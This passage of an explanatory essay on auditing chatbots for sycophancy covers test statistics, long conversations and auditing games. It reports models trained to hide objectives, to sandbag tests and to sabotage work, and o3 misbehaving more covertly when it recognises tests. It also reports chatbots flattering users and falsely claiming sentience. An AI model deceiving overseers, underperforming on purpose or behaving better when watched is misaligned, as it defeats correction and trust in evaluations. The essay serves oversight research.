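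Cultures also differ, and a Reddit forum's idea of a proper apology may not be shared in Osaka or Lagos. OpenAI similarly writes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest, for example, that a tutor for children might reasonably be more encouraging than an adviser to professionals, and they propose no universal limit on praise.

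A strict limit on agreement could also make a chatbot contradict people who are right. Suppose 1,000 customers tell the shop's chatbot what they believe the return period is, and 900 of them are correct. The shop is choosing between two versions:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a customer who is wrong (100 customers) | 10 | 1 |
| Contradicts a customer who is right (900 customers) | 0 | 45 |
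| Total mistakes | 10 | 46 |

Version B looks ten times better on a test that counts only wrongful agreement, but it makes more than four times as many mistakes. An auditor should therefore report both kinds of error.

A pass mark for sycophancy is easiest to defend where the facts are clear and a mistake could hurt somebody. For example, a shop could reasonably promise that its chatbot will not agree that a recalled heater is safe, however much the customer insists. Nobody has a comparable basis for deciding how often the chatbot may praise customers' questions.

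### Long conversations and memory

A chatbot that gives way to the user in 1% of its replies would do well on most tests made of single questions. But over 200 replies, it would have an 87% chance of giving way at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), assuming the replies were independent. In practice, later replies build on earlier ones, so a chatbot that has agreed that a user's neighbours are spying on them may be more likely to discuss how to catch the neighbours.

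Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, distinguish four levels of evidence about a chatbot:

- model: what training has done to it;
- response: how it answers fixed questions;
- interaction: how it behaves over a whole conversation;
- deployment: how the finished product works with real users, rules and oversight.

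Like Seth and Sankarapu, they want claims to match the evidence. A good score on single questions would not justify telling parents that the chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager to talk to every night, since that depends on the teenager and on the memory, instructions and safeguards around the model.

One experiment tested three models with four sets of instructions to show how much context matters. Instructing Claude Opus 4.7 to help users check its answers raised its score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every set. The experiment was not about sycophancy, but it is a good reason not to assume that a safeguard will work on one model because it works on another.

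Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of single responses are cheaper and that their results are easier to compare. They suggest testing whole conversations under fixed conditions to make those results comparable too.

Averages can hide changes within a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested professional help about equally often on ChatGPT's website. But GPT-4o did this most often around its fourth reply and less often after that, while GPT-5 did it more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is much better for a user whose delusion is getting worse.

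Conversations of people who report being harmed by chatbots last longer than most tests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Such messages, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. This does not prove that length causes the problem, because people may also keep talking to a chatbot that says it loves them.

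Less is known about how memory affects sycophancy. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats without memory, so they did not test its effect.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose an auditor holds 3,000 independent conversations with a chatbot and it never encourages a delusion. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. When p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Across 100 million conversations, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 failures.

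ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If each started one conversation a week, ChatGPT would reach 100 million conversations in less than a day.

The tests are also unlikely to be independent. An auditor might write 100 scenarios and use software to produce 30 versions of each, for a total of 3,000 tests. If the chatbot handles one version of a scenario well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra version adds less information than a new scenario would. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as about 440 independent ones.

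| Tests, all without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures this allows in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million independent tests | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 3,000 independent tests | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 scenarios, 30 versions each, correlation 0.2 | About 1 in 150 | About 680,000 |
| 100 scenarios, 30 versions each, rewording makes no difference | About 1 in 34 | About 3 million |

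If there are no failures, the auditor can't calculate the correlation from the results and has to estimate it from other tests.

Grading errors weaken the result further. The automated judge in *PersistBench* missed about a fifth of the replies that people considered unacceptable. With such a judge, 3,000 independent tests without a recorded failure would be consistent with up to about 125,000 failures instead of 100,000. Some testers also record only the model's most likely answer to each question. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question because a model that gives in to users 20% of the time could otherwise appear never to do so.

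All these limits depend on the test conversations resembling real ones and on the chatbot not behaving better because it recognises a test.

Auditors can do better by concentrating on the people most at risk. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user who shows signs of a delusion. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include only about three of these. If the auditor instead runs all 3,000 tests on such conversations and finds no failures, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to 100,000 conversations out of 100 million. That allows only about 100 failures among them. The auditor would still need a realistic way to imitate these users, and would learn nothing about the other 99.9 million conversations.

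### What an audit can still establish

An auditor can detect that a new version is more sycophantic than the old one even with an imperfect measure. Suppose the shop's old chatbot wrongly agrees with the customer in 15 of 300 test conversations (5%) and the new one does so in 36 of the same 300 (12%). If the two were equally sycophantic, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 such comparisons. OpenAI could have made the same comparison before releasing the GPT-4o update, and 300 conversations would probably have been enough, because the change was neither rare nor subtle.

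The auditor should use the same questions, judge and website for both versions, so that most faults in the test affect both equally. Some faults will still affect them differently, since Gupta and colleagues found that one change in wording could push two models in opposite directions. Repeating the comparison with two or three wordings would show whether the result depends on the wording.

An auditor can also make a company explain what it means by sycophancy. A claim that a chatbot is "less sycophantic" is nearly impossible to check. The company should have to specify the behaviour, the kind of conversation, how the user reached the chatbot, who judged the replies, and how often the chatbot contradicted users who were right, so that somebody else could repeat the test.

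Outsiders have checked developers' claims to some extent. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on ChatGPT's website, which supports what OpenAI and many users had said, but the finding comes from only 14 conversations with each model there. The later studies of praise and personal conflicts cover GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they use the researchers' own tests and do not repeat the developers'. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared several generations of Google's Gemini models using 8,830 scored replies. It found that more sycophantic replies also tended to be less truthful, but warned that the same automated judge had given both scores at once, so the link might partly reflect how the judge scores replies.

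An auditor with access to the company's records could also count complaints about flattery before and after each update. Companies already study how people use their products, but Vishwarupe and colleagues object that measures such as clicks and retention show whether a product meets the company's goals, not the user's. Users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it, and that counted in favour of releasing it. An auditor could check how often the model had told the user something false or unwise in conversations that received a thumbs-up.

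## Whether auditors can find traits a model does not show

When an auditor reports no sycophancy, the chatbot may have none, or the auditor may have missed it. Nobody can tell which in a normal audit, because nobody knows which traits the model really has. Researchers have therefore planted known traits in models and asked auditors to find them.

### Anthropic's blind auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 biases for this software, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and taught Claude about them. Claude learned to cater to the biases whether or not this helped the user, and to hide this objective when questioned. The trait resembles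 sycophancy, except that Claude tailored its answers to the reward model and not necessarily to the user.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send messages through an API and did not find it, despite extensive efforts.

One successful method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Claude did not reveal its hidden objective when responding as the assistant, but Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns people can label. Some patterns connected with the hidden objective became active even when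 the question was innocuous.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game alone cannot show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) revisits the game and explains that the earlier internal tools worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour back to the training data. Without that data, auditors using those tools found the objective less than 3% of the time. A new tool, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, raised this to 12–15%.

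Much of the auditors' success in 2025 therefore probably came from access to the training data. This is a little discouraging for real audits, because a trait that arises naturally may not come from any particular set of documents that an auditor could find.

### When clean models look guilty

Anthropic's teams examined only one model, which did have a hidden trait, so the exercise could not test whether they would wrongly accuse a clean one. The UK AI Security Institute tested for both missed traits and false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models for auditors to examine. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability by doing badly on a test. The other three were clean, but the team could give them odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

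The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three clean models as sandbaggers. In a second round, they had up to 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. They classified two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

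Auditors got a sandbagger right only if they were at least 90% confident that it was sandbagging, and a clean model right only if they were no more than 50% confident that it was. Retraining on a single worked example from the test was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the clean models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still use this method without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

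Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two models with no sabotage training. An automated tool held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

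The automated tool alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage, but these examples were lost when the tool averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the examples by reading the most suspicious conversations. An auditor who receives only a company's summary of its automated tests could miss similar evidence.

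### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software can start afresh each time, so researchers can use it to measure how often a method works. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents that do different parts of an audit.

The first agent investigates a model freely, using chat, internal tools and searches of the training data. In the 2025 game it found the hidden objective 13% of the time, held back by its tendency to fixate on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

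The second agent writes a test for a trait that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the trait from one without it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* lists excessive deference to the user among the ten traits in this experiment. The agent had more trouble with subtle traits, such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research, and with a trait that rarely appeared, writing code that only seemed to solve a problem.

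The third agent holds hundreds of conversations without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten planted traits, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to confirm them.

These figures suggest that testing for a known trait is much easier than discovering an unknown one. An auditor looking for sycophancy has the easier job because the attorneys general have already named it, but the auditor of a new model may have to discover a trait that nobody has thought of.

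### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tests auditing tools on many more models than these games did. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 traits, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught some models the trait through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then trained all the models not to admit having it.

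Sheshadri and colleagues found that before concealment training, models taught a trait through conversations admitted it in about 9% of answers to probing questions, and models taught through documents admitted it in about 51%. After the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, those rates fell to about 1% and 2%. An auditor therefore learns very little from asking such a model whether it flatters people.

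An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and the table shows how often it succeeded with each additional tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue pieces of text outside a conversation, with a second AI model suggesting varied texts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
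| Writing the start of the model's reply, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools hardly helped without the second AI model, because the investigating agent used them badly or not at all. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because the models often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to waste time on false leads.

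The agent's success rate depended heavily on how a model had learned its trait and how strongly it had been trained to conceal it. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. With the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

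The agent's success at finding sycophancy depended on the kind. It reliably found flattery by chatting with the models, since flattery appeared in nearly every answer. But it found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts, because that trait shows only when the user is wrong. When it could read Petri's longer conversations, it succeeded in 41 of 64. Another planted trait made models increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy when it read Petri's accurate descriptions of the behavior.

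The scoring was generous, because the agent made ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right. An audit firm that sent a regulator ten accusations, nine of them false, would soon lose its reputation. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's models would probably investigate better.

### What each kind of access adds

An auditor with only a chat window can find traits that appear often or in situations the auditor thinks to try, but can miss others. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model to praise users' faulty reasoning only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, and another version to always point out the fault. Ten kinds of trick prompt, with 100 answers to each, did not distinguish the two versions.

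The best AuditBench tools needed only control over the raw text sent to a model, which is slightly more access than a chat window gives. A company could grant this control without revealing any weights. It can also help people get around a model's safeguards, which is a reason to offer it only to auditors.

Auditors can learn more if they are allowed to retrain a copy of the model, because a model that already has a hidden trait seems to learn it faster than one that does not. Kane and colleagues trained two models, one with a hidden tendency to praise faulty reasoning and one without, on 450 examples of such praise, letting only 5% of their weights change. The model with the hidden trait picked up the behaviour faster. The method also worked for the four other traits they planted, and for seven AuditBench models chosen because they showed their traits clearly. But the auditor has to suspect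 a particular trait to write the examples, and the result does not reveal when the trait appears.

It is less clear whether seeing a model's internals helps auditors. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered internal activity helped somewhat with the easiest models but made results slightly worse with models that had the stronger concealment training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer tool, a small add-on trained to make a model describe what it has learned. An agent using it succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report about the same success rate, 58.0%, for their best tool, which did not need the model's internals.

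With the add-on, a copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game also disclosed 16 of its 52 habits, up from two, but it never stated the objective behind them. An auditor who learned that a chatbot puts chocolate in recipes and flatters cooks would have useful findings, but might not realise that both habits came from the same fault in training.

Training data can reveal that kind of cause, and so can the people who did the training, although none of these experiments tested interviews. Interviews would spoil an auditing game because the staff know what they planted. Staff at a real company may not know about a trait that arose by accident, but they can explain what they rewarded and what worried them. Before the GPT-4o update, interviews at OpenAI could have revealed the testers' unease and the new reward for thumbs-up ratings.

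### The case for deeper access

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that outside testers should get much more than a chat window, mainly because models increasingly recognise tests. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, researchers removed passages from the model's written reasoning in which it considered whether it was in a test, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Testers can run this experiment only if they can edit the model's reasoning.

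A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's translation tool found signs of this in 16% of conversations in one coding test, although the model never mentioned it. The signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training. Anthropic warns that the tool sometimes invents details, so a tester should look for other evidence before relying on what it produces.

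Apollo Research asks for the model's full written reasoning, permission to retrain it, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to its internal activity. It also proposes that outside testers get access equivalent to whatever the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they do not need it. This seems sensible because it puts the burden of explanation on the company, which knows what its own testers found useful. Apollo tests models for frontier developers, so it would benefit from better access, but the experiments it cites support its argument.

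Deeper access adds to companies' worries about leaks and misuse. Apollo suggests that testers could work in isolated environments, though it leaves the technical details to future research. Some requests carry less risk. For example, a developer could retrain a model on its own servers with examples the auditor supplies, and give the auditor only the retrained model's answers. Kane and colleagues point out that developers already sell retraining as a service and could adapt it for audits.

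### How planted traits differ from natural ones

Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them through brief extra training, which can leave clear traces inside the model, whereas a natural trait may build up gradually from millions of examples. Auditors in a game also usually know there is something to find.

Planted traits may be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers who plant them often try to hide them from auditors, while most natural sycophancy is easy to see. The GPT-4o update was not trained to deny that it flattered people, and its users noticed the flattery within days.

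There is a little evidence on natural traits. Kane and colleagues tried their retraining method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompt that made the model rage at users or recommend hard drugs. The model learned to fake running code much more readily than the other two behaviours when 10% of the trainable weights were free to change. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which answer to expect, and they did not measure how often the method misses a trait or raises a false alarm.

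A success rate from a game also cannot simply carry over to real audits, because real audits may involve far fewer bad models. Take an imaginary auditor who catches 80% of models with a hidden trait and wrongly accuses 20% of clean ones:

| | Game: 50 of 100 models have the trait | Real audits: 5 of 100 models have the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Correct accusations | 40 | 4 |
| False accusations | 10 | 19 |
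| Share of accusations that are correct | 80% | 17% |

The auditor is equally skilled in both columns, but in the second column most of the accused companies have done nothing wrong. A regulator should therefore treat an accusation as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

### Grading audit firms with planted flaws

Planted flaws could still show whether one auditing firm is better than another. Marks suggested to VentureBeat that a developer could give a new model to people with a record of finding hidden goals, and be somewhat reassured if they found none. An accreditation body could create such records by giving each firm a set of models, some with planted flaws and some without, and the same access and time it would have in a real audit.

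An accreditation test needs clean models, because a firm that accused every model would find every flaw. In the British game, careful auditors came close to doing this by accident. None of AuditBench's 56 models is clean, and anybody can download them and practise, so an accreditation body would need new models and would have to keep them secret.

The body would also need many planted flaws to estimate a firm's success rate precisely. If a firm found 9 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it found 45 of 50, the range would narrow to about 78% to 97%. Fifty full audits would cost far more than any firm could afford, but the body could use short exercises and build a record over several years.

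Most exercises would not need a frontier model. The accreditation body could write the files of an imaginary developer and include a test log showing that staff retrained the model after its safety test, which a competent firm should notice. Another exercise could test whether firms count sycophancy correctly. The body would set up a shop chatbot to agree with mistaken customers in exactly 10% of conversations, using replies that everyone accepts are sycophantic. If one firm reported 4% and another 11%, the body would know which firm's count to trust, at least on clear cases.

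Firms would probably try harder in an exercise than in an ordinary audit for a paying client. The body could address this as the Gujarat researchers did, by not telling auditors which pieces of work it would check. With a developer's agreement, it could put a flawed model or a false record into a real audit and reveal it before the firm finished its report. If the firm failed to report the flaw, the body could read its working papers to learn whether it had missed the flaw or found it and left it out.
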